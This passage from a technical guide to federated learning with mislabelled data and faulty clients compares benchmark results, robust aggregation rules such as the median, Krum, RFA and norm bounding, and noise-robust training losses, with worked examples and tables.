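| FedAvg | 72.96 | 68.92 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 60.44 | 79.34 |
| Co-teaching | 59.71 | 75.16 |
| FedRN | 46.72 | 74.24 |

FedNoRo beats FedAvg by 8.5 points in FNBench and trails it by 3.7 in the FedSO paper. The last three methods, which are also designed for wrong labels, do better relative to FedAvg in the FedSO paper than in FNBench. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.64, where −1 would mean the ranking is completely reversed.

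Both experiments used the "worst" human labels. They also used the same type of network, batch size and learning rate, and averaged the last ten rounds over three seeds (separate runs with different random numbers). The main differences were these:

| | FNBench | FedSO paper |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 100 | 20 |
| Average images per client | 500 | 2,500 |
| Clients taking part in a round | 10 | All 20 |
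| Rounds | 120 | 300 |
| Average number of passes over each image | 60 | 1,500 |

The share of clients taking part in each round is one likely cause of the reversal. FNBench tests the same human labels on four splits of the data across clients. FedNoRo trails FedAvg by 1.3 points on the even split, then leads by 0.6 with a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0, by 8.5 with 0.5, and by 13.0 when each client gets only a few blocks of images sorted by class. The overall share of wrong labels never changes, so most of FedNoRo's advantage seems to come from handling uneven data. When only 10 of 100 clients take part, the class mix changes from round to round. When all 20 clients take part, every average covers the whole dataset, so there is less instability for FedNoRo to correct.

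The amount of training probably matters too. In another FNBench experiment, with artificial label noise, FedNoRo led FedAvg by 4.7 points with batches of 128 images, but trailed it by 0.2 points with batches of 64 and by 1.2 with batches of 32. Smaller batches mean more training steps in each round, so FedNoRo's lead disappeared as clients trained more. Clients in the FedSO experiment made 25 times as many passes over their images as those in FNBench.

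Neither explanation fully accounts for FedNoRo's 16-point drop between the papers. The method may also have struggled to separate clean clients from noisy ones when there were only 20 clients with similar noise rates. With so few clients, each misclassified one would hold about 5% of the data instead of 1%.

Tuning could also have played a part. Both teams mostly kept the settings from each method's original paper, which may suit one federation better than the other. Neither team was neutral, and people usually know best how to get good results from their own methods. Jiang developed FedELC and helped develop FedNoRo, whose lead author also worked on FNBench, while Peng, Zeng and colleagues were promoting FedSO.

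Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the 16-point difference, because FedNoRo's standard deviation in the FedSO paper was only 0.4 points. The two teams drew different splits, but only an extremely unlucky draw would lower the score by 16 points.

A fairly simple experiment could separate the two main explanations. It would run FedAvg and FedNoRo on 100 clients, once with 10 taking part in each round and once with all 100, and record the score after every round. Comparing the runs after equal numbers of passes over the data would show the effect of participation, and following each run over time would show the effect of longer training. Until somebody runs this test, the FedSO results are the better guide for 20 institutions that all take part, and FNBench is better when few clients take part in each round.

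### Tuning without clean labels

Most methods have settings, such as the learning rate or the number of warm-up rounds, and these can matter more than the choice of method. In the FNBench experiment on batch size, FedAvg scored 79.5 with batches of 32 and 64.3 with batches of 128.

An experimenter who chooses settings by their scores on clean labels is using information that a real federation may lack. Choosing them on the test set is worse, because it also inflates the final score. The realistic alternative is to hold back some of the clients' own labels, errors included. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of these are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over $C$ classes, a model with true accuracy $a$ will agree with the noisy labels at a rate of

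$$a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\frac{\varepsilon}{C-1}.$$

With ten classes and 40% label noise in the validation data, models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% score 48.9% and 43.3%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.6, so the comparison needs more validation data.

This fails when the errors are systematic. Suppose a hospital labels every scan from one old machine as healthy, and those labels are wrong for 40% of the hospital's patients. A model that learns the mistake agrees with all of the hospital's labels, while a perfect model agrees with only 60%. Tuning on those labels would select the model that learned the mistake. A few hundred scans checked by experts would help, though with 200 scans, an accuracy of 80% still has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points.

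Each method should get the same validation data and the same number of tuning attempts. If the experimenter tries 50 settings for a new method and one for each competitor, the comparison partly measures tuning effort.

### Seeds and paired comparisons

Results also vary with the random seed used in training. In experiments by Peng, Zeng and colleagues with ten clients, the noisy-label method FedCorr averaged 49.2% on CIFAR-10 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points. Huang and colleagues fixed a single seed for their benchmark, which makes a result repeatable but can't show whether another seed would have changed the ranking.

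The spread of scores across seeds also depends on what the seeds change. Peng, Zeng and colleagues kept the same clients and the same wrong labels in all three runs of their main tests, so the standard deviations reflect only randomness in training, not how much the scores would vary with a new split or new errors.

It is best to repeat the whole construction several times and give every method the same split, errors and seed within each repetition. The experimenter can then analyse the differences between two methods directly. Here is an invented example with five repetitions:

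| Repetition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70 | 64 | 75 | 68 | 73 | 70.0 |
| Method B | 72 | 65 | 77 | 71 | 74 | 71.8 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |

If we treat the two rows as unrelated samples, the difference of 1.8 has a standard error of 2.8 and could easily be chance. But much of the variation comes from some splits being harder for both methods. For the paired differences, the standard error is

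$$\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}=\frac{0.84}{\sqrt5}=0.37,$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of repetitions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.8 points in favour of B.

Three repetitions are rarely enough to show that one method is better than another. If two methods are equally good, one of them will still win all three a quarter of the time. If we count only wins and losses, it takes six wins out of six to bring this chance below 5%.

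### Equal compute

Comparisons should count the extra work a method does to train several models or prepare the network in advance. Peng, Zeng and colleagues gave every method the same number of rounds for its final model, but FedSO also used 100 rounds of pretraining without labels and trained two additional models. On CIFAR-10, this brought its total computation to the equivalent of about 354 rounds, compared with 200 for FedAvg, and more than doubled the number of communication rounds.

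Giving FedAvg more rounds would also be unfair, since its accuracy falls late in training. A better comparison lets competitors use the same kind of preparation. When Peng, Zeng and colleagues gave other methods FedSO's pretrained network, the score of INCV, an older method for selecting reliable labels, rose from 72.9% to 86.2%. FedSO's lead over the best competitor shrank from 4.1 points to 1.6.

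Sometimes a method should be compared with a simple baseline that uses the same amount of communication. FedRecover reached about 76% on FEMNIST when it received a fifth of the usual client updates. *Decoding FL Defenses* reports that retraining from scratch with only the honest clients and the same amount of communication reached about 80%.

### A checklist for reading a robustness claim

1. Check how far plain FedAvg fell on the corrupted data. If it barely fell, the test says little about any defence.
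2. Look for the method's accuracy on clean data, and make sure its loss starts from that figure.
3. Find out whether the score comes from the last rounds or the best one.
4. Look for results by class and by client, particularly for rare classes and unusual sites.
5. Discount claims that rest on MNIST alone or on evenly split data.
6. Read how the experimenter split the data. Results on natural clients deserve more weight than the word "realistic".
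7. Compare the number of clients, the share taking part and the amount of training with the federation you have in mind.
8. Ask who chose each method's settings, how many they tried, and whether they used clean labels.
9. Check whether the repetitions include new splits and new errors, and whether the methods faced the same ones.
10. Add up all the training, including pretraining and helper models.
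11. Look up the competing methods' scores in another paper. If they differ widely, find out why before trusting either ranking.

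## Replacing the average at the server

The easiest defence to install is a robust aggregation rule, which changes only the formula the server uses to combine the clients' models. Such rules limit how far one client can move the result, but they also limit honest clients with unusual data, which can reduce accuracy more than the faults would have.

### Five robust rules

The coordinate-wise median treats each model parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values for that parameter and keeps the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two. The trimmed mean also sorts the values for each parameter, but drops the $m$ highest and $m$ lowest and averages the rest.

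Krum compares whole models. For each client $i$, the server adds up the squared distances from its model $w_i$ to the models closest to it:

$$s_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2.$$

The set $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ nearest models, where $n$ is the number of clients in the round and $f$ is the largest number of faulty clients the operator expects. The model with the lowest score becomes the new shared model, and the server discards the others. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring models instead.

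The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' models,

$$\arg\min_z\sum_k\alpha_k\lVert z-w_k\rVert,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is client $k$'s share of the data. With squared distances, the same formula would give the ordinary mean. Without the square, a distant model pulls no harder than a near one. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, built a method called RFA on this rule. The server starts from a guess $z$ and gives each client the weight

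$$\beta_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\max(\nu,\ \lVert z-w_k\rVert)},$$

where $\nu$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weighted average of the models becomes the next guess, and three to five repetitions usually come close to the exact answer.

Norm bounding limits the length of each client's change to the shared model during a round. If a change is longer than a threshold $\tau$, the server shortens it to $\tau$ without altering its direction. The server then averages all the changes as usual.

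| Rule | What the operator must choose in advance | Use with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Nothing | Difficult |
| Trimmed mean | How many values to drop at each end | Difficult |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | The largest number of faulty clients; for Multi-Krum, also how many models to keep | Difficult |
| Geometric median | Nothing about the faults | Yes, at about three times the communication |
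| Norm bounding | The threshold $\tau$ | Yes, if clients shorten their own updates |

In their usual form, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum count every client equally. RFA still weights clients by how much data they hold, which has a drawback in small networks. If one client holds more than half of the data, its model is the geometric median, because no other point has a smaller weighted total distance to the clients' models. In the four-centre dataset described earlier, the largest centre holds 65% of the scans, so RFA would return that centre's model unchanged, including any effects of bad labels.

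### Robust rules under secure aggregation

Under secure aggregation, the server cannot sort the clients' values or compare their models. Cryptographic methods exist for doing this on hidden inputs, but Pillutla and colleagues point out that they are most efficient for linear functions such as a weighted average. RFA gets around the problem by turning the geometric median into a series of averages:

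1. The server sends its current guess $z$ to the clients.
2. Each client measures the distance from its own model to $z$ and calculates its weight $\beta_k$.
3. The clients submit their weighted models and their weights through the secure protocol, so the server learns only the weighted average.
4. The server uses this average as its next guess.

Three passes are usually enough, so RFA needs about three times as much communication as FedAvg. Norm bounding needs only one pass, because a client can shorten its own update before masking it.

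Both arrangements rely on clients to do this arithmetic correctly. A hospital with swapped labels or a phone with a broken camera will still do so, but a Byzantine client could report an enormous weight. Pillutla and colleagues exclude such clients from their analysis because no rule built only from secure averages can withstand clients that misbehave during aggregation.

### One faulty client and two with a rare class

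An invented example with a single parameter shows the drawbacks of the rules. In one round, ten clients with equal amounts of data send updates to the server. Seven honest clients send 0, two honest clients with a rare class send 5, and one client with wrong labels sends −2. The nine honest clients average 10/9, or about 1.11, which is the value the server should find. The second column of results replaces −2 with −100, which a software fault might produce.

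| Rule | Faulty client sends −2 | Faulty client sends −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.8 | −9.0 |
| Norm bounding, $\tau=5$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Median, geometric median, Krum with $f=1$ | 0 | 0 |

With −2, the plain mean is closest to the right answer, the trimmed mean is second, and the median is worst because the rare class has no influence on it. With −100, the trimmed mean and the median don't change, but the plain mean is now about ten units off, which makes it the worst of the three.

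Norm bounding does fairly well in both columns, but only because $\tau=5$ happens to be a good threshold. With $\tau=2$, it would also shorten the updates of the two rare-class clients, and the result would be 0.2 in both cases.

### Why the plain mean can beat robust rules

Peng and colleagues proved a general version of this result for wrong labels. They consider clients with equal amounts of data that all take part in every step. A share $\delta$ of them have poisoned labels. Two quantities decide the comparison:

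- $\xi$ is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient.
- $A$ is the largest distance between any poisoned client's gradient and the same average.

If we treat the numbers in the example as gradients, $\xi$ is 3.89, while $A$ is 3.11 in the first column and 101.11 in the second.

The theorem assumes that both quantities stay bounded throughout training. It also assumes that the training error has a lower bound, that its gradient changes smoothly, and that gradients vary by a limited amount between one client's records. The error function need not be convex, so the result can apply to neural networks.

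A rule counts as $\rho$-robust if its output is never farther from the honest average than $\rho$ times the largest honest deviation. No rule can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$, or below 1 if that is smaller, and no rule qualifies once half of the clients are poisoned. After long training, the remaining error, measured by the average squared gradient, is at most of the order

$$\rho^2\xi^2\ \text{ for a robust rule},\qquad \delta^2A^2\ \text{ for the plain mean},$$

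with the same constant in both cases.

The term for the mean comes from a simple identity. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient of all clients, $\bar g_h$ that of the honest ones and $\bar g_p$ that of the poisoned ones, then

$$\bar g-\bar g_h=\delta\,(\bar g_p-\bar g_h).$$

The length of the right-hand side is at most $\delta A$. In the example, the right-hand side is $0.1\times(-2-1.11)=-0.31$, which is the difference between the plain mean and the honest one. By definition, a robust rule deviates by at most $\rho\xi$. The rest of the proof follows these deviations through the training steps.

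Because $\rho$ cannot be arbitrarily small, the mean has the better guarantee even when $A$ is somewhat larger than $\xi$. $A$ can be up to 1.25 times $\xi$ when one client in ten is poisoned, and up to 2.5 times when three in ten are. These are worst-case guarantees, so a robust rule may still do better on a particular dataset.

Peng and colleagues also proved that no method without outside information about which clients are honest can do much better than the mean when $A$ is no larger than $\xi$. Their proof uses two federations in which the server receives the same ten sets of gradients. In the first, nine honest clients agree and the tenth is poisoned. In the second, the tenth client is honest but has rare data, and one of the other nine is poisoned. The server must produce the same model in both cases, although the right answers differ, so its error in at least one of them is at least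 of the order of $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$.

The theorem covers clients that send a gradient, smoothed with their earlier ones, after every step. FedAvg's clients take many steps before they send anything, so the theorem is only a guide for FedAvg.

### Experiments with one poisoned client

Peng and colleagues ran experiments with ten clients, one of which swapped the labels 0 and 9, 1 and 8, and so on. When each client held a single class, plain averaging did best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although it was less accurate than without poisoning. When the data were evenly split and the model was softmax regression, plain averaging did clearly worse than the robust rules.

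They then varied the Dirichlet parameter and the share of labels flipped at the poisoned client, using a small neural network on MNIST. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent. FABA repeatedly drops the update farthest from the average. LFighter groups clients by their gradients and discards the smaller, denser group.

| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped at the poisoned client | Mean | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
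|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 94.4 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 94.2 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 94.1 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3 | 80.5 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6 | 80.1 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1 | 72.6 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

In the most uneven split, the mean beat every robust rule at every flipping rate. The trimmed mean was 14.5 points behind even when all labels were correct. Flipping every label at one client lowered the mean's score by 9.5 points and the trimmed mean's by 7.5, so the mean won because the robust rules did badly on clean, uneven data, not because wrong labels harmed it less.

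Uneven data alone is no reason to prefer averaging, because the best choice also depends on how badly the client is affected. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and all of the client's labels flipped, FABA and LFighter beat the mean by about 11 points. When at most 40% of its labels were wrong, the mean did best at every Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 or below.

Moderate corruption can be harder to filter out than heavy corruption. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, FABA's accuracy was 90.0% when 60% of the client's labels were wrong and 94.3% when 80% were wrong. The more heavily corrupted client was presumably easier to recognise as the outlier. A test that flips every label can therefore overstate how well a filter handles ordinary labelling mistakes.

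### Results from FNBench

Peng and colleagues tested one poisoned client among nine clean ones. With FNBench's artificial noise, almost every client has some wrong labels, so a rule that discards clients has no clear group to discard. The table gives Jiang and colleagues' F1 scores in per cent for data splits with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The artificial noise is symmetric, and the column headings give its maximum rate.

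| Rule | CIFAR-10, up to 40% | CIFAR-10, up to 80% | CIFAR-100, up to 40% | CIFAR-100, up to 80% | CIFAR-10N, human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62.69 | 44.47 | 39.59 | 26.07 | 72.96 |
| RFA | 64.34 | 46.10 | 41.04 | 25.32 | 75.71 |
| Median | 63.40 | 47.52 | 27.71 | 17.41 | 71.09 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.74 | 41.01 | 33.28 | 17.69 | 64.04 |
| Krum | 27.59 | 19.56 | 8.20 | 4.29 | 29.94 |

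RFA's lead over FedAvg in the first column is small and depends on the setting. FNBench tests CIFAR-10 under 12 combinations of split and artificial noise. RFA beat FedAvg in six of them but scored 0.35 points lower on average. On news texts with four categories, RFA led FedAvg by 1.7 to 4.6 points under all four noise patterns.

The median is more useful on CIFAR-10 when the noise is heavier. With noise rates of up to 80%, it beat FedAvg by 1.9 points with a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0, by 3.1 with 0.5, and by 5.0 when each client had only five blocks of images sorted by class. But in the five-block split, it was 16 points worse than FedAvg under pair flips, so the gain depends on the type of noise.

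The median fails on CIFAR-100, scoring 11.0 against FedAvg's 32.3 in the sorted split with noise of up to 40%. The worked example suggests why. Each client in that split holds at most 20 of the 100 classes, so only about two of the ten clients in a round have any images of a given class. The other eight train the model to predict that class less often, and the median falls among their updates. On CIFAR-10, about four clients in ten have a given class, so the median is closer to a balanced vote.

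The trimmed mean has the same problem, and its setting makes it worse. Jiang and colleagues assumed that up to 30% of clients were bad, so the trimmed mean drops the three highest and three lowest of the ten clients' values for each parameter and keeps only four.

Krum does badly everywhere because it uses only one client's model per round, but how far it falls behind FedAvg depends on how different the clients are. On CIFAR-10N, it trailed by 12.8 points with an even split, by 24.2 with a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0 and by 43.0 with 0.5. On Clothing1M, where the clients are almost identical, the gap was only 1.9 points, though the pretrained network and the use of best-round scores may also have narrowed it.

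### The cost on clean data

A robust rule can lower accuracy even in rounds without faults. The best evidence on this for large federations comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who compared the rules on CIFAR-10 data split unevenly among 1,000 clients. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the rules with ten clients and evenly split data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each rule lost compared with plain averaging when nothing was corrupted.

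| Rule | Ten clients, even data (Kritharakis and colleagues) | 1,000 clients, uneven data (Shejwalkar and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | Not tested | 0.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Geometric median | Not tested | 2.0 |
| Median | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Krum | 7.0 | 39.7 |

How much accuracy the trimmed mean loses depends on how many values it drops. Shejwalkar and colleagues set the number of dropped values to the number of compromised clients in the round. With no compromised clients, the trimmed mean is the plain mean, which may be why it did not lower accuracy. In the most uneven split that Peng and colleagues tested, dropping one value at each end lowered accuracy by 14.5 points, since the dropped value may come from the only client with much data on a class.

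*A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (Makris, Dousis and colleagues, 2026) also uses clean data, and compares plain averaging, the median and five other methods with ten clients. Every method lost accuracy when the data was split unevenly among clients, and none was best throughout. An operator should therefore measure how much accuracy a rule loses on a split like the federation's own.

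### Filtering around the geometric median

A gentler approach uses the geometric median only as a reference point. The server discards models too far from it and takes the ordinary average of the rest. In the example with −100, the reference point is 0. A cut-off distance of 6 removes the faulty client and keeps the two with the rare class, so the average is 1.11, the mean of the honest clients. With −2, the filter removes no clients and the result is 0.8, the same as plain averaging.

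A distance filter suits random damage to the parameters, such as memory errors. If each of $d$ parameters is off by a random amount with standard deviation $s$, the model moves by about $s\sqrt d$. An error of about 0.01 in each of a million parameters therefore moves the model by about 10, which may stand out from normal differences between clients. Wrong labels push the model in a particular direction and may not move it far, so the filter is less likely to catch them.

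The cut-off matters as much here as the threshold does in norm bounding. With a cut-off of 4, the filter would remove both rare-class clients but keep the client that sends −2. The method can run under secure aggregation if each client checks its own distance and sends a weight of zero when that distance exceeds the cut-off.

### Learned client weights

Instead of comparing parameters, a server can compare how well the shared model fits each client's data. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, do this in a method called ARFL. Each client reports the shared model's average loss (its error) on the client's own training records. ARFL then looks for model parameters and client weights $\alpha_i$ that minimise

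$$\sum_i\alpha_iL_i+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\frac{\alpha_i^2}{m_i},$$

where $L_i$ is client $i$'s loss, $m_i$ is its number of records, and the weights add up to one. The first term favours clients with low losses. The second keeps the weights close to the clients' shares of the data, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. With a very large $\lambda$ the weights are those of FedAvg, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero the client with the lowest loss gets all the weight.

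For a given model, the best weights are

$$\alpha_i=\frac{m_i}{M_p}\max\left(0,\ 1+\frac{M_p(\bar L_p-L_i)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the number of clients that receive a positive weight, always those with the lowest losses. They have $M_p$ records in total and an average loss of $\bar L_p$. The server alternates between training the model and updating the weights. For clients that did not take part in the latest round, it uses the last loss they reported.

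Suppose the ten clients in the example have 100 records each and $\lambda$ is 1,000, the total number of records. The seven ordinary clients each have a loss of 0.4, the two with the rare class 0.9, and the mislabelled client 2.0. ARFL gives the ordinary clients a weight of 12.2% each, the rare-class clients 7.2% each, and the mislabelled client zero. The weighted average is 0.72, between the trimmed mean and the plain mean. It would be the same if the mislabelled client sent −100, because the weights depend on the losses.

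ARFL still reduces the weight of clients with rare data. If the rare-class clients had a loss of 1.6, their weights would fall to 1.8% each. The method also relies on clients to report their losses truthfully. It could run under secure aggregation if the server told each client its weight, but the server would still see the individual losses.

Li, Ngai and colleagues tested ARFL on CIFAR-10, split evenly among 100 clients, and on FEMNIST, with 1,039 writers as clients. In the corrupted runs below, half of the clients had either randomly shuffled labels or strong pixel noise. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

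| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, shuffled labels | CIFAR-10, noisy pixels | FEMNIST, clean | FEMNIST, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 73.6 | 47.0 | 73.6 | 82.1 | 39.7 |
| RFA | 71.4 | 40.3 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 52.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.0 | 52.3 | 73.5 | 79.4 | 42.4 |
| ARFL | 73.4 | 69.7 | 73.3 | 82.3 | 81.4 |

ARFL has a very large advantage on shuffled labels, and the FEMNIST result comes from natural clients. But every label at the affected clients was shuffled, which makes their losses unusually easy to tell apart from those of unaffected clients. The pixel noise on CIFAR-10 did no harm under plain averaging, so no rule had any damage to repair.

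The scores on clean data are less informative than they look. Li, Ngai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to the total number of records for corrupted data but to 10,000 times that number for clean data. At the larger value, ARFL's weights are almost identical to FedAvg's, so the two methods were bound to score about the same. An operator who doesn't know whether the data are corrupted has to choose one value for both cases, and the table doesn't show how ARFL scores on clean data at the smaller value.

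### A trusted dataset at the server

If the server has trusted data of its own, it can test each client's model directly. Kritharakis and colleagues compute the loss of every returned model on the trusted data, then split the models into a low-loss and a high-loss group using two-means clustering, which starts from the lowest and highest losses and assigns each model to the nearer group. The server then averages the low-loss group. The limit proved by Peng and colleagues does not apply to this method, because the server can use the trusted data to distinguish between two federations that send the same updates.

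In the experiments, five of the ten clients reversed their labels in the same way from round 15 onwards. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after that point averaged 64.9% with the trusted data, 31.8% with plain averaging and 65.1% with Multi-Krum. On MNIST the figures were 98.4%, 36.7% and 49.8%. Multi-Krum probably failed on MNIST because the five poisoned models resembled one another as closely as the honest ones did.

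The comparison puts the other rules at a disadvantage because they generally need an honest majority. It also favors the method that uses trusted data by giving the server so much of it. The server took its trusted images from the standard test set and kept part of that set for scoring. For CIFAR-10, this gave it 5,000 trusted images, as many as each client had for training. A hospital network would rarely have that much verified data to spare.

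The data were also evenly split, which hides a weakness in the clustering. Two-means always produces two groups when losses differ, even if no client is faulty. Suppose the mislabelled client in the example leaves, and the remaining clients have losses on the trusted data of 0.9 if they hold the rare class and 0.4 if they don't. The server will discard both clients with the rare class. Including that class in the trusted data might lower their losses, but two-means would still split the clients whenever their losses differed. A safer version would discard a client only if its loss exceeded a limit chosen from clean runs.

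The server must also see each client's model to test it, so this method does not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

### Language models and large fleets of devices

Comparing whole models takes a lot of computation when each has billions of parameters, and normal differences between clients can hide a fault. *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a language model. These layers contain very few of the model's parameters, about 38,000 of 124 million in the smallest version of GPT-2.

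FedLNS works as follows:

1. The server records how each client's training changed the normalisation layers.
2. It compares these changes with the latest ones from every client it has seen, using the median and the typical distance from it.
3. A statistical test decides whether the clients in the round form one group or two.
4. If there are two groups, the server keeps the one that deviates less and averages its complete models.

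Unlike two-means clustering, this procedure can conclude that there is only one group, so it doesn't have to discard anyone in a clean round.

Li, Park and colleagues trained three types of language model from scratch with 200 clients. Faulty clients learned to predict wrong words, the language-model equivalent of wrong labels. When 40% of clients were faulty, FedLNS had lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) than all six competing methods for all three models, on both even and uneven data. The largest reduction was 18.6%.

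These results apply better to a federation of companies than to a fleet of phones. The server needs a permanent identity for each client and a record of its past updates, but a phone may take part only once. The server also needs to see each client's normalisation parameters, which secure aggregation hides. In the experiments, the same clients were faulty throughout, and none tried to disguise its changes. The models also started from random parameters, so the experiments don't show how well the method works for fine-tuning an existing model, which is a more common use of private text.

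For large fleets, Shejwalkar and colleagues remain the better guide. Even with 1% of clients compromised, ten times the share they consider practical for data poisoning, attacks on robust rules lowered accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Norm bounding protected the model about as well as more complicated rules. Limiting how many records each client may contribute was also highly effective against poisoned data, because the strongest data poisoning attacks relied on very large numbers of flipped labels. The training program on each device can enforce this limit without showing the server any individual update.

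### When a robust rule is worth using

Norm bounding is a sensible default for almost any federation. It protects against software faults that produce enormous updates, and in the largest comparison it did not reduce accuracy on clean data. The operator can set the threshold from the typical length of updates in normal rounds, and secure aggregation can supply the average length. The threshold should be high enough not to affect updates from clients with rare classes.

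A stronger rule makes sense when some clients may send wildly wrong models and the others have similar data. In one experiment by Kritharakis and colleagues, half of the clients reversed the direction of their updates. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 1.9% accuracy, the median 2.3% and Multi-Krum 65.5%. The median failed because honest clients were not a majority. When Pillutla and colleagues had faulty clients send models designed to reverse the sign of the average, FedAvg usually broke down completely, while RFA continued to learn.

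For ordinary labelling mistakes on uneven data, plain averaging at the server, combined with client-side training that handles wrong labels, is usually the better choice. Krum is hard to justify in any federation where clients differ. Robust rules also have few models to compare in very small federations. If one of four hospitals may be faulty, the trimmed mean averages only two values per parameter, and Krum scores each model by its distance to a single neighbour.

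A simple calculation helps with the remaining cases. If a rule costs $c$ points on clean data and saves $g$ points when a fault occurs, it pays off on average when the probability of a fault is above

$$\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

In the label-flipping experiment on CIFAR-10 by Kritharakis and colleagues, Multi-Krum lowered accuracy by 0.7 points when no labels were flipped and raised it by 33.3 points when they were, so it would be worth using if such a fault had more than a 2% chance of occurring. In the 1,000-client experiment, the median scored 84.2% on clean data, while plain averaging still reached 85.1% with 0.1% of the clients poisoned. Switching to the median would therefore lower accuracy even if the attack were certain.

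## Training on wrong labels

A robust aggregation rule acts only after clients have trained on their wrong labels. The methods in this section change the training. Some use a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels, while others leave out suspicious records, treat noisy clients differently, or try to correct the labels.

### Memorisation

Networks tend to learn correct labels first and memorise wrong ones later. Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, a loss of $-\log p_j$ for a record with label $j$, where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to that label. The gradient with respect to the model's class scores is

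$$p-e_j,$$

where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $e_j$ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere. Early in training, correctly labelled cats all push the model the same way, while mislabelled cats push it in various directions, so the model learns what cats look like. Once it gives "cat" a probability of 95%, a correctly labelled cat has a gradient of only 0.05 for its label, while a cat labelled "dog" still has one of nearly 1. The wrong labels now dominate training, and a large network can fit them one by one.

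Peng, Zeng and colleagues measured this by training models on half of each client's data. The table shows how often the models predicted a wrong label.

| Dataset | Wrong labels the model trained on | Wrong labels it had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial noise | 36.3% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, artificial noise | 59.2% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, human errors | 64.2% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-100N, human errors | 68.1% | 12.4% |

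A model that has trained on a label is therefore a poor judge of whether that label is right.

### When the warm-up period disappears

Many methods try to use the model before it has memorised much. They train normally for a warm-up period, then use the model's losses or predictions to find wrong labels. In FNBench, Jiang and colleagues set this period to 20% of all rounds for several methods.

When data were evenly split and every client had the same noise rate, Jiang and colleagues saw test accuracy rise and then fall, as the theory of memorisation predicts. When noise rates differed between clients, they no longer saw this pattern, whether or not the data were evenly split, and they did not establish why.

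One possible reason is that the noise changes from round to round. If noise rates range from 0% to 80% across 100 clients and the server picks ten at random, the average rate among the ten will usually be between 26% and 54%. Clean clients also keep sending useful updates late in training, which may offset what the noisy ones have memorised.

Accuracy can still peak early and then fall when clients differ only in their class mix. In experiments by Peng, Zeng and colleagues, clients had different class mixes but all had 40% wrong labels, and many methods peaked within the first 50 rounds. The accuracy of FedEFC, which estimates transition matrices, fell from 78.1% to 66.1% on CIFAR-10. An operator whose clients differ in noise rate can't count on a visible peak to show when to end the warm-up, so it is worth testing several warm-up lengths.

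### Collapsed features

Wrong labels also harm the features a network learns. An image network first turns each image into a list of numbers (its features), and a final layer turns these into class scores. Jiang and colleagues ran test images through trained models and computed the singular values of the features' covariance matrix, which show how much the features vary in each direction. The 20 largest values became clearly smaller as label noise increased. This effect, called dimensional collapse, leaves the final layer with less information for telling classes apart.

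They then added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SVD}}=\frac{1}{d^2}\lVert K\rVert_F^2.$$

Here $K$ is the correlation matrix of the $d$ features, and $\lVert K\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. The eigenvalues of $K$ add up to $d$, so the penalty is smallest when they are all equal, meaning the features vary equally in every direction.

With symmetric noise of up to 40% on CIFAR-10, the penalty raised FedAvg's F1 score from 73.4 to 75.7 and Co-teaching's from 72.9 to 77.8. It helped 17 of the 18 methods. The penalty may simply have helped them cope with uneven data, since it comes from work on that problem and the comparison has no runs with clean labels. The results therefore don't prove that collapsed features caused the original losses. Still, the penalty adds little overhead to an existing method.

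### Symmetric cross-entropy

A robust loss limits how strongly an implausible label can affect training. Symmetric cross-entropy combines ordinary cross-entropy with a reversed version, in which the prediction and the label swap roles. With the usual weights, it is

$$\ell=-0.1\log p_j+A(1-p_j),\qquad A=-\log 10^{-4}\approx9.2.$$

The number $10^{-4}$ replaces the zeros in the label, whose logarithm would be infinite. The gradient becomes

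$$(0.1+A\,p_j)(p-e_j),$$

so a label has little effect while the model considers it unlikely. The table compares the size of the gradient for the recorded label.

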